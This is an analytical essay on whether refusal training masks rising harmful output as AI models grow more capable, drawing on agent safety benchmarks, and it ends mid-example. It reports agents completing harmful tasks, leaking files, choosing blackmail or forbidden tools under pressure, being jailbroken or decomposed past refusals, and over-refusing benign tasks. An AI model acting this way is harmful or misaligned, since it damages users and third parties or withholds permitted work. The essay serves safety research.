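Some benchmarks of computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, separate what an agent attempts from what it completes. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) reports an attempt rate alongside a success rate based on the results of the agent's actions. Ding and colleagues do the same in OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 desktop tasks. A task counts as attempted if the agent proceeds without explicitly refusing in at least one of three runs, and an attack counts as successful if the agent does the harm in at least one run.

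The instructions in OS-BLIND are benign. For example, a user might ask an agent to follow the steps in an email that turns out to be phishing. The attempt rate therefore measures whether the agent notices the danger and refuses, which is not quite the same as measuring whether it complies with a harmful request.

All six open agents attempted every task, so differences between them reflect how well they carried out the harmful steps. EvoCUA-8B completed the harm in 79 percent of the 14 tasks about sabotaging the computer, and EvoCUA-32B did so in all of them. A benchmark that counted only refusals would give these two agents the same score.

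Compliance and competence can also move in opposite directions. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) developed MOSAIC, a method in which an agent plans, may check the plan for safety, and then acts or calls a special refusal tool. They trained open models to work this way and added the same structure to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training them. The table shows results on AgentHarm, where the harm score runs from 0 to 1.

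| Model | Refused | Harm score when not refused | Overall harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, before | 0% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, with MOSAIC | 92% | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, before | 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, with MOSAIC | 91% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 74% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with MOSAIC | 87% | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4, before | 94% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4, with MOSAIC | 88% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

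GPT-4o's recorded attempt rate fell from 100 percent to 8 percent and its score per attempt more than doubled, but the scoring probably exaggerates both changes. GPT-5 scored 0.68 on benign versions of the tasks and only 0.11 on the harmful ones, although it was recorded as refusing none. It was probably holding back in ways that the refusal count missed, which would make c too high and p too low in the "before" rows. The overall score, which doesn't depend on how those runs are labeled, fell for both models.

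The open models have refusal figures from both before and after training, so their results are easier to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B attempted half as many harmful tasks after training, its score per attempt fell slightly, and its overall harm score halved. Training aimed at agents can therefore lead a model to refuse harmful tasks that it still attempted after chat training. Phi-4 refused 43 percent of benign tasks before training and 19 percent after. It also attempted twice as many harmful tasks after training, and its overall harm score rose by half although its score per attempt fell slightly.

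### Safer plans from stronger models

Capability could also make agents safer, if a stronger model is better at predicting a plan's consequences. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 long tasks with simulated tools. Some tasks are ambiguous requests from well-meaning users, such as booking tickets with "the card we used last time". In others, a malicious user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps or plants instructions in a file.

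A second model read the full record of each run and judged whether every step was safe. Averaged over seven kinds of work, the share of safe runs ranged from 3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 79 percent for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. Models that follow instructions better were generally safer. One would expect the opposite if capability mainly made agents better at doing harm.

The measure, however, leaves out runs that broke down for technical reasons before anything unsafe happened. With S safe runs, U unsafe runs and F excluded failures,

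safe rate = S / (S + U)

unsafe share of all runs = U / (S + U + F)

In an invented example, a weak model attempts 100 tasks and has 60 failures, 8 safe runs and 32 unsafe runs, while a strong model has 5 failures, 57 safe runs and 38 unsafe runs on the same tasks. Excluding failures, the strong model's safe rate is 60 percent and the weak model's is 20 percent, but the strong model has more unsafe runs. The safe rate covers only runs that get far enough to judge, while the amount of harmful output also depends on how many runs get that far.

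Excluding failures makes sense if the aim is to keep inability from counting as safety. For that reason, *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that use phone apps, leaves out runs in which the agent never reaches the planted attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rates don't measure how reliably an agent carries out its tasks.

The rule seems to have removed few or no runs from the main results. For every model, each published rate equals a whole number divided by one of the same nine case counts, which add up to 570. Excluded failures therefore can't explain the link between capability and safety.

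The benchmark's definition of "safe" may explain some of it. When the user is malicious, a run counts as safe only if the agent detects the intent and refuses or stops before doing harm. A weak agent that misses the intent and fails at the task could count as unsafe without harming anyone, so the benchmark measures judgment more than completed harm.

The comparison also mixes size with release date. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama-3.1's safe rate only from 3.3 to 4.7 percent, and going from 8 to 32 billion raised Qwen3's from 5.2 to 6.1 percent. The large gains came between successive releases, from 17 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 61 percent for Gemini-3-Pro and from 34 percent for GPT-5 to 68 percent for GPT-5.1. Newer safety training could explain those gains as well as greater capability could.

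### Does completed harm rise with capability?

The matched studies show that models refuse less when they have tools. They don't show that harmful output rises with capability, because they score tool calls or answers instead of completed tasks, and most compare models from different developers. But the eight models in Rodríguez and colleagues' study include three same-family pairs, which show how refusal changes with size.

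| Model | Refused in chat | Refused when told to use tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |

The two Qwen3 models refuse almost equally often in chat, but with tools the larger one complies with about 70 percent of the requests and the smaller one with 46 percent. Unless the larger model is much worse at the tasks, it also produces more harmful output. This pattern fits a null result that holds only in chat, and the Gemma-4 pair shows a smaller version of it.

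In the Llama pair, by contrast, compliance with tools falls from 90 percent in the smaller model to 39 percent in the 70B model. Similarly, the larger Qwen-2.5 model in the language experiments fetched fewer pages for harmful English requests. Harmful output would still rise if the 70B Llama model were more than 2.3 times as likely as the smaller one to finish a task it attempts. That is plausible on long tasks, since a modest difference per step produced a larger ratio in the invented ten-step example. In all three pairs, the researchers identified compliance with tools from calls to particular functions, so they could have counted a botched call as a refusal.

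OS-BLIND measures completed harm, and two of the open model families it tests come in several sizes. On tasks in which the agent itself causes the harm, for example by sending out a confidential file, the success rate rose from 91.5 percent for EvoCUA-8B to 96.5 percent for EvoCUA-32B. For OpenCUA it was 97.2 percent at 7 billion parameters, 98.6 percent at 32 billion and 95.0 percent at 72 billion. The drop seems to come from the largest model's errors on multi-step tasks, not from caution. Every agent scored above 90 percent, so the test leaves little room for a trend in either direction.

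Among the closed models, Claude 4.5 Opus did harm on 48 percent of the 300 tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 73 percent. They differed most on fake pop-up windows, which Opus often recognised and Sonnet usually trusted. Splitting a task into subtasks can remove this kind of protection. Of the 43 tasks that Sonnet had tended to refuse, it did harm on 28 percent when it saw the user's instruction and on 79 percent when it saw only a list of subtasks written by another model.

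The evidence that refusal doesn't fully carry over to tool use is therefore much stronger than the evidence that completed harm rises with capability. The EvoCUA agents show such a rise directly, but they never refused, so their results can't show that refusal was hiding it. The Qwen3 and Gemma-4 pairs come closer to showing a hidden effect, but only for compliance.

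## Correlations across many models

Closely matched models, such as two sizes of Qwen3, are scarce, so researchers often test every model they can get and correlate capability with safety across all of them. They can learn from this whether more capable released models tend to be more harmful, but not what would happen if a developer made one of those models more capable, because released models also differ in developer, release date and training recipe.

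Suppose one developer does little refusal training. Its three models score 10, 20 and 30 on a capability test, and their harmful output rates are 6, 9 and 12 percent. A stricter developer has models that score 30, 40 and 50, with rates of 2, 5 and 8 percent. (These numbers are invented.) Within each company, harmful output rises by 3 points for every 10 points of capability, but across all six models the correlation is exactly zero. The covariance has two parts:

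Cov(k, H) = average covariance within developers + covariance of the developers' averages

Here the first part is +20 and the second is −20. This is confounded suppression, and the developer is the common cause. Developers can flatten the relation further by releasing only models that pass a safety test.

A correlation across only a few models can also be large by chance. If the true correlation is zero, the measured one will usually fall between about −0.75 and +0.75 with seven models, between −0.43 and +0.43 with 21, and between −0.31 and +0.31 with 40. The real ranges are wider because models from the same developer resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models.

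### What counts as a safety score

This line of work began with *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. More capable models look safer on those benchmarks, but this may be because the questions take knowledge or reasoning to answer.

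Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models fairly consistently, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The researchers also tried to predict each model's individual answers, using either one trait shared by two benchmarks or a separate trait for each benchmark. Using separate traits raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032 for benchmarks of the same safety concept. They caution that safety concepts may have many dimensions, so weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly made.

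Capability may therefore be uncorrelated with one safety benchmark but correlated with another that has the same label. One label can also cover tests that measure different things. The study's "unsafe behavior" group includes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, on which a model looks less safe the more questions it answers correctly. That test roughly measures competence, while a refusal benchmark roughly measures compliance. Averaging the two could show no trend with capability if more capable models both know more and refuse more.

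Averaging did produce a null result in a related case. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful prompts and compared how models ranked on them with how they ranked on nine established safety tests. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the average of all nine tests, τ was −0.02 (95 percent interval −0.39 to +0.36). For the seven that measure whether a model refuses, τ was 0.67 (0.48 to 0.84). The other two check a model's output for harmful language and tended to rank the models in the opposite order. The two kinds of test cancelled each other in the average, so this null result is not evidence about whether two effects cancel inside a model.

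### An audit of agent benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They correlated the models' ranks, not their raw scores.

Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off with seven models that disappeared with 18. Among the seven, models that were better at recognising harmless agent runs on the R-Judge benchmark tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Seven models are too few, since unrelated rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.64 in either direction about one time in seven. They confirmed this by drawing random sets of seven from their 18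 models, and a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation for 18 models isn't stable either, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time was left out.

The researchers also gave the models fictional scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Among 21 models, capability and avoidance of these acts had a correlation of −0.44 (95 percent interval −0.85 to +0.09), so the more capable models tended to behave worse. When the researchers added 19 newer models, the correlation across all 40 shrank to −0.16 (interval −0.54 to +0.22). Among the added models alone, it was +0.07.

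These figures don't establish that the relation went away, because the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. The correlations within developers suggest that the panel mixes opposite trends. The table includes the six developers with at least four models, and a positive number means that a developer's more capable models were safer.

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Models |
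|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

Each row alone is weak evidence. With four models, a perfect correlation, whether positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of it in resisting jailbreaks. The null result for blackmail and leaks therefore comes from a panel that mixed developers and had too few models. It is also a poor test of cancellation, because sending a threatening email in a simulated office takes little skill.

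### Jailbreaks and the ceiling

The jailbreak scores come from 50 StrongREJECT prompts. The researchers first used a single role-play template, but 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish among them. Plain harmful requests distinguish the models even less well. Every model refused between 83 and 100 percent of the openly harmful prompts in XSTest, another benchmark.

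Averaging over three jailbreak templates removed the ceiling. No model had a perfect score any more, and safety scores across the enlarged panel of 41 models ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. Yet the correlation with capability among the original 21 models was only +0.08. With the ceiling gone, the small and mixed panel can still explain this null result. Across all 41 models, the correlation was +0.34 (interval +0.03 to +0.60), so more capable models tended to give less harmful help. The change between the two panels could again be chance, as its interval runs from −0.14 to +0.69.

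The templates date from 2023, and developers have had years to train against them. If the developers of the most capable models did so most thoroughly, we would expect the +0.34 correlation on these prompts and could infer little from it about newer attacks.

### Capability and completed harmful tasks

AgentHarm comes closest to measuring harmful output, because its score depends on how much of each harmful task an agent completes. A refusal and a failed attempt both count as safe. Wang and colleagues list AgentHarm and GPQA scores for 18 models. The rank correlation between GPQA and harm, calculated from those scores, is about −0.12, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.55 to +0.37, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

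Capability probably does have an effect here, despite the null result. In a nearly identical panel of models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on harmless customer-service tasks that also require tools. If more capable models are better at using tools, they should also complete more harmful tasks, unless something offsets that advantage. The most obvious explanation is that they comply with harmful requests less often.

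Within families, harm rises in some and falls in others. The harm scores below are 1 minus the published safety scores.

| Family | Models | GPQA | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8B, 70B | 30, 47 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| Amazon Nova | Lite, Pro | 42, 47 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | mini, full | 40, 54 | 0.69, 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | nano, mini, full | 50, 65, 66 | 0.58, 0.49, 0.40 |

With only 44 tasks, a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. Taken at face value, though, the larger Llama model does twice as much harm as the smaller one, while the larger OpenAI models do less harm than the smaller ones. The line across all 18 models is flat partly because it averages such opposite slopes.

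The small Llama model has the best safety score of all 18 models, and incompetence is a likely reason. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, only 39 percent of its outputs were valid. In the tool-use tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, which also drew on AgentHarm, this model complied with 90 percent of requests and the 70B version with 39 percent. If those rates applied here, the harm score per attempt would be about 0.12 for the small model and 0.56 for the large one, an increase that would more than offset the large model's lower compliance. This calculation is only suggestive because the two studies used different instructions.

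These scores aren't enough to determine whether the AgentHarm null result is a cancellation, because the published list doesn't separate refusals from failures. Wang and colleagues also had a second language model judge how often each model refused, and these refusal rates correlated with the safety scores at 0.69. Refusal therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference between models.

### A null that concerns compliance alone

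*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) removed competence from the comparison almost entirely. It gave agents tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. Each task came with two tools that supposedly achieve the same result: a safe one that always returns an error, and a forbidden one that the agent is explicitly warned would cause harm. Up to 12 messages then put increasing pressure on the agent to finish, for example by bringing a deadline closer. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

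The average score under pressure was 46.9 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 79.0 percent. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that a model's general capability is "largely decoupled" from its tendency to misuse the tools. The scores are too spread out for a floor or ceiling effect to explain this finding.

The forbidden tool takes no inputs, so even a weak model can operate it. The score is therefore close to a compliance rate, although nobody asks the agent for anything harmful. This means a flat relation between capability and the score can't come from lower compliance offsetting greater competence. If anything, a flat relation is evidence against such cancellation, because if more capable models are just as ready to take a forbidden action, they will do more harm wherever that action requires skill.

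But this null result has the same weakness as the others. The models come from many developers, and differences in training could hide an effect of capability on compliance, as in the six-model example. The result may also depend on small details of the prompt. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names and left the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

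### Gemma-3 on old and new prompts

Comparing model sizes within one release avoids differences in developer and release date. Deniz and colleagues tested four sizes of Google's Gemma-3. For each size, the table shows how far the model fell short of a perfect safety score on the nine established tests, the share of its answers to the newly generated prompts that were unsafe, and the share of factual questions it answered without a false claim.

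| Model | Shortfall, established tests | Unsafe, new prompts | No false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 6.7% | 6.2% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.5% | 8.6% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6% | 15.6% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.8% | 14.5% | 86% |

The four models differ by about one percentage point on the established tests, but on the new prompts the largest model gives more than twice as many unsafe answers as the smallest. The new set has nearly 1,800 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain that difference, though it could explain the small dip between 12B and 27B. The researchers also read replies from a separate set of attacks and found that the larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full.

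The judge marked answers as safe or unsafe without testing whether they would work. If larger models also give more accurate harmful answers, as their factual scores suggest, usable harmful output rose by more than the table shows. On these prompts, refusal training didn't offset the effect of model size.

The size of the rise is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting figures for Gemma-3-27B under the same judge. The main results rate 85.5 percent of its answers as safe, but a separate comparison of two judges lists only 13.5 percent. Both figures are below the 1B model's 93.8 percent, but the first is 8.3 points lower and the second is 80.3 points lower.

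The flat result on the established tests isn't clear evidence of cancellation either. It averages seven refusal tests with two tests that tend to rank models in the opposite order, which could be enough to make it flat. The Gemma pattern also doesn't appear in every family. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, were all safe on about 99 percent of the new prompts. These scores are near the maximum, so harder prompts might reveal either a rise or a fall with size.

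### Successive models from one developer

Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor in a system card, the safety report they publish at release. Scores on direct harmful requests soon leave little room to show improvement. Meta reported that attacks on a StrongREJECT test succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time for Muse Spark 1.1, so a successor can hardly do visibly better.

External tests of both models on the same prompts show how much the choice of prompts matters. Deniz and colleagues found these safety rates for three developers' models.

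| Earlier and later model | Established tests | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 97.3%, 95.6% | 68.0%, 96.9% |
| Claude-3.5, Claude-4.5 | 99.3%, 96.9% | 99.3%, 93.2% |
| Grok 3, Grok 4 | 94.0%, 97.0% | 72.0%, 68.6% |

On the established tests, every model scores at least 94 percent, and GPT-5 looks slightly less safe than GPT-4o. On the new prompts, GPT-5 gives unsafe answers about a tenth as often as GPT-4o. That drop probably outweighs any gain in competence, so GPT-5 is likely the less harmful model on those prompts. But OpenAI had also moved to safe-completion training by then, so the comparison can't show that greater capability caused the improvement. Claude's and Grok's shares of unsafe answers rose on the new prompts, but by less than GPT's fell.

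Agentic scores can differ even more between releases. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B had a harm score of 0.22 on AgentHarm, and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, had 0.61. The models have the same number of parameters and similar GPQA scores (46.7 and 50.0 percent), so general capability can't account for much of the difference. The newer model may refuse less, or it may be better at using tools, which a science exam like GPQA doesn't measure. The AgentHarm score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

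## Measurements that can tell a hidden effect from no effect

Models from different companies differ in too many ways for a correlation to isolate the effect of capability on harmful output. A developer, or a researcher with enough computing power, could train a set of models that differ only in size and refusal training, and test them on two matched sets of prompts. Varying size, refusal training and prompts would test different explanations for why a benchmark shows no change in harmful output as capability increases.

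### Building the experiment

The experiment starts with several sizes of one model family, all with the same pretraining data and post-training recipe, so differences in developer and release date can't explain the result. The recipe can fix the number of refusal examples, which tests whether capability by itself makes a model refuse more. Alternatively, it can fix a stopping rule, such as training every model until its harmful output rate, H, falls to 0.04 on the benchmark. A stopping rule reproduces what happens when a developer gives more capable models more refusal training, and it makes H on the benchmark the same at every size by construction. Each size also needs several training runs, because chance differences between pretraining runs affect which jailbreaks work.

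Next, the researcher trains a second version of each model from the same pretrained weights, with ordinary examples in place of the refusal examples. If H rises with size among these versions but not among the refusal-trained ones, refusal training was hiding an effect of capability. If H doesn't change with size in either group, capability probably makes little difference on those prompts. Dombrowski and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing safeguards from finished models, but doing so can damage a model's other abilities.

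Geneticists use the same logic when they knock out a gene. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* gives an example in which gene A affects gene C directly and also through gene B, which compensates, so C stays steady when A changes. Once B is knocked out, changing A changes C. The paper proves that such "hard" interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes, can recover a causal diagram even when paths cancel. The proof assumes no hidden common causes and that each direct effect is detectable once the other paths are blocked. In the experiment on language models, changing model size corresponds to changing A, and leaving out refusal training to knocking out B. Halving the refusal training would be only a "soft" intervention, under which compliance could still fall as capability rose and the two effects could still cancel.

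Finally, every benchmark request needs a partner with the same goal in another form, such as a Swahili translation or a version with tools. The partners test whether the flat line is a local null. With B for the benchmark prompts, D for the new ones, and k₁ and k₂ for the capability of a small and a large model, the main estimate is

[H<sub>D</sub>(k₂) − H<sub>D</sub>(k₁)] − [H<sub>B</sub>(k₂) − H<sub>B</sub>(k₁)]

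This measure is the change in harmful output with capability on the new prompts, minus the same change on the benchmark. In the invented example below, competence is 0.40 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one. Without refusal training, both models have a compliance of 0.90, meaning they attempt 90 percent of all requests. Refusal training lowers compliance to 0.10 for the small model and 0.05 for the large one on the benchmark, but only to 0.30 and 0.25 on the new prompts.

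| Refusal training | Prompts | H, small model | H, large model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Benchmark | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Yes | New | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| No | Benchmark | 0.36 | 0.72 | +0.36 |
| No | New | 0.36 | 0.72 | +0.36 |

The main estimate is 0.08 − 0 = 0.08, or 32 extra usable answers per 400 requests. If each model answers 400 requests of each kind and the answers are independent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.14. The last two rows test whether skill matters more on the new prompts than on the benchmark, as it might if the new prompts were long agentic tasks. The change is the same in both rows, so the 0.08 comes from refusal training working differently on the two sets of prompts.

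A difference of differences can reveal opposite effects that an average hides. *SameFact* (2026) measured how strongly the same safety facts influenced a model's first action under two framings and two sets of options. For a Mistral model, changing the options lowered this influence by 4.3 percentage points on average. But it raised the influence by 9.7 points under one framing and lowered it by 18.3 under the other, a difference of 28 points.

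### The same table under other explanations

The next table gives the results that different explanations predict. Each pair of numbers is for the small model and then the large one.

| Explanation | c, benchmark | H, benchmark | H, new prompts | H, no refusal training | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation on the benchmark only | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.72 | 0.08 |
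| Cancellation on both sets | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.36, 0.72 | 0 |
| Floor effect on the benchmark | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.0004, 0.0008 | 0.12, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.72 | 0.12 |
| No effect | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.36, 0.36 | 0 |

A positive estimate means that the benchmark result doesn't carry over to the new prompts, but either cancellation or a floor effect could produce it. The benchmark compliance rates show which one did, as they did for the cancelling and blocked pairs. An estimate of zero could mean that capability has no effect, or that refusal training offsets the effect equally well on both sets of prompts. Only results from the versions without refusal training can distinguish these two cases.

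### Checking what the scores mean

A low H is uninformative if the model didn't understand the request or couldn't act on it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, scores failure to do anything useful separately from safe and unsafe actions. When the researchers took away the agents' screenshots, unsafe actions fell from 13.0 to 4.1 percent of cases, mostly because the agents had become less able to act. Failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3 to 77.0 percent, and among the remaining cases the unsafe share hardly changed, from about 20 to about 18 percent.

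Researchers could measure comprehension by asking each model to summarize the requests, as Nawal and colleagues did in their language experiments. Compliance and competence also need separate scores, but a reply can be hard to classify. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a model without the right tools may reply that it can't do a task and then explain how. They therefore label a statement of inability separately from a refusal on grounds of harm, and one reply can contain both.

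Each harmful request also needs a harmless partner of similar difficulty, such as a question about making soap paired with one about making a poison. Suppose a model gives usable answers to 1 percent of the harmful requests. If it answers 90 percent of the harmless ones well, refusal is a likely explanation. If it garbles most of the harmless ones, it probably lacks the skill, and if it refuses most of them, its training has made it refuse too much. When a test leaves out the harmless requests, a model that refuses everything can look safe, as the title of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a paper on encoded prompts, suggests.

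Most studies use a second language model as the judge, and its errors can create or hide a trend. Suppose it flags a share s of the usable harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The measured rate is then

measured H = sH + f(1 − H)

If s and f are the same for both models, the measured change in H is the true change multiplied by (s − f), so a true change of zero is also measured as zero. But suppose both models have an H of 0.12 and the judge catches 90 percent of their usable harmful answers. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of the small model's other replies and 2 percent of the large model's, H will seem to fall by 7 percentage points from the small model to the large one.

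The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the measured rate of harmful responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions given to one judge model. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across these versions. Averaged over six models, rates moved by up to 13.4 percentage points across all versions, and by 10.8 points when only surface wording changed. Using one wording throughout wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some models' scores moved more than others'. Evaluators therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions for every model size, training version and type of prompt.

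### Grounding safety measurements in capability

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues argued that researchers who study how fine-tuning affects safety should choose training settings that meet a stated capability goal. Earlier researchers often chose settings arbitrarily, which made their safety results hard to compare. The group fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. On four of the datasets, including one of school mathematics, they could check the answers to identify the most capable version. They then tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions from existing benchmarks.

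Some apparent losses of safety were losses of ability. After Qwen-3-4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, an automated judge rated 49 percent of its replies to safety questions as harmful, up from 27 percent. The training had taught the model to answer with a single letter, and it often did the same on the safety questions. The judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm.

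The choice of measure also changed the conclusions. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, and the two agreed more closely in larger models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they often moved in opposite directions during training. A trend with model size could therefore partly reflect better measurement of the larger models.

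The same study tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts fine-tuning to preserve refusals. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics.

| Version | Correct answers | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The most accurate version keeps nearly all of the gain in mathematics and is almost as safe as the safest version, which loses most of that gain. But on a science dataset, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model was less accurate and more harmful than the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

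Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied small models in English and didn't test how H changes with capability. But their results are a reason to check that the versions with and without refusal training are equally capable before attributing a difference in H to refusal. They recommend always measuring the coherence of a model's replies to safety questions. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model.

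### Why finding no difference isn't enough

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 300 independent prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers is H, the chance of this result is (1 − H)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when H is about 0.01. The 95 percent upper limit on H is therefore about 1 percent. For n prompts with no harmful answers, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts. If the 300 prompts are ten minor variations on each of 30 requests, the limit could be as high as 10 percent, because the variations on a request may all succeed or fail together.

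Samples of about 30 requests are common enough to matter. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tests ten open models on 850 requests each but, because of the cost, tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 each.

Comparing two models raises the same problem. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be unlikely if the models did not differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that a small enough test will never detect a difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that the models are equivalent.

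An equivalence test presumes that the models differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The researcher chooses a margin, m, the smallest difference that would matter, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. With each test at the 5 percent level, the models count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

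In the invented example, both refusal-trained models have an H of 0.04 on the benchmark. With 400 requests each, the 90 percent interval for the difference between them is about −0.023 to +0.023, which is narrow enough to establish equivalence within 0.03 but not within 0.01. If the true rates are equal, each model would need about 6,600 requests for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence within 0.01.

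The margin has to suit the quantity being measured. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was only about 0.2 standard deviations. *SafeStart* (2026), a paper on running large models more cheaply, uses a margin of 3 percentage points for the increase in the rate of harmful answers after a change to the model. Its test is one-sided because only an increase would be a problem. But if the rate before the change is 1 percent, this margin would allow it to nearly quadruple.

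Some researchers let the data determine the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support, because with more than 11,000 trials even a trivial effect is statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such a margin as a bound on the size of an effect, not as proof of equivalence. One of its comparisons had an estimate of −0.08 standard deviations but could exclude only effects of 0.43 or more, so it counts as inconclusive. For a safety claim, the margin should preferably be set in advance, since even a very noisy test will show equivalence within some margin.

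A successful equivalence test shows that H is nearly the same for two models, but it doesn't show why. The models would pass even if the effects of capability and refusal training cancelled out on the benchmark. Supporting "no effect" also requires H to be equivalent among the versions without refusal training.

### Data from several environments

Outsiders often can't train models without refusal, but they can compare data from several environments, meaning different conditions in which the same variables are measured. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) assumes that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. If capability were the only direct cause of harmful output, the relation between them would be the same in English and Swahili. If harmful output rose with capability in Swahili but stayed flat in English, some other variable, such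 as compliance, would also have to matter. This difference would not show whether refusal had cancelled the effect in English or blocked it.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains why this method often can't identify the causes. The method usually needs very many environments or special assumptions, it tests only the environments in the data, and differences between environments may not affect the relevant variables. When there are many variables, the paper recommends first dropping those that don't help predict the outcome, which assumes faithfulness. If nobody had measured compliance, this step could drop capability because its effects cancel.

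Chang and Taskin (2026), in *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability*, look for a causal order that fits several datasets at once. They give an example of a cancellation that misleads a search of a single dataset:

X₁ = noise

X₂ = aX₁ + noise

X₃ = bX₁ + cX₂ + noise

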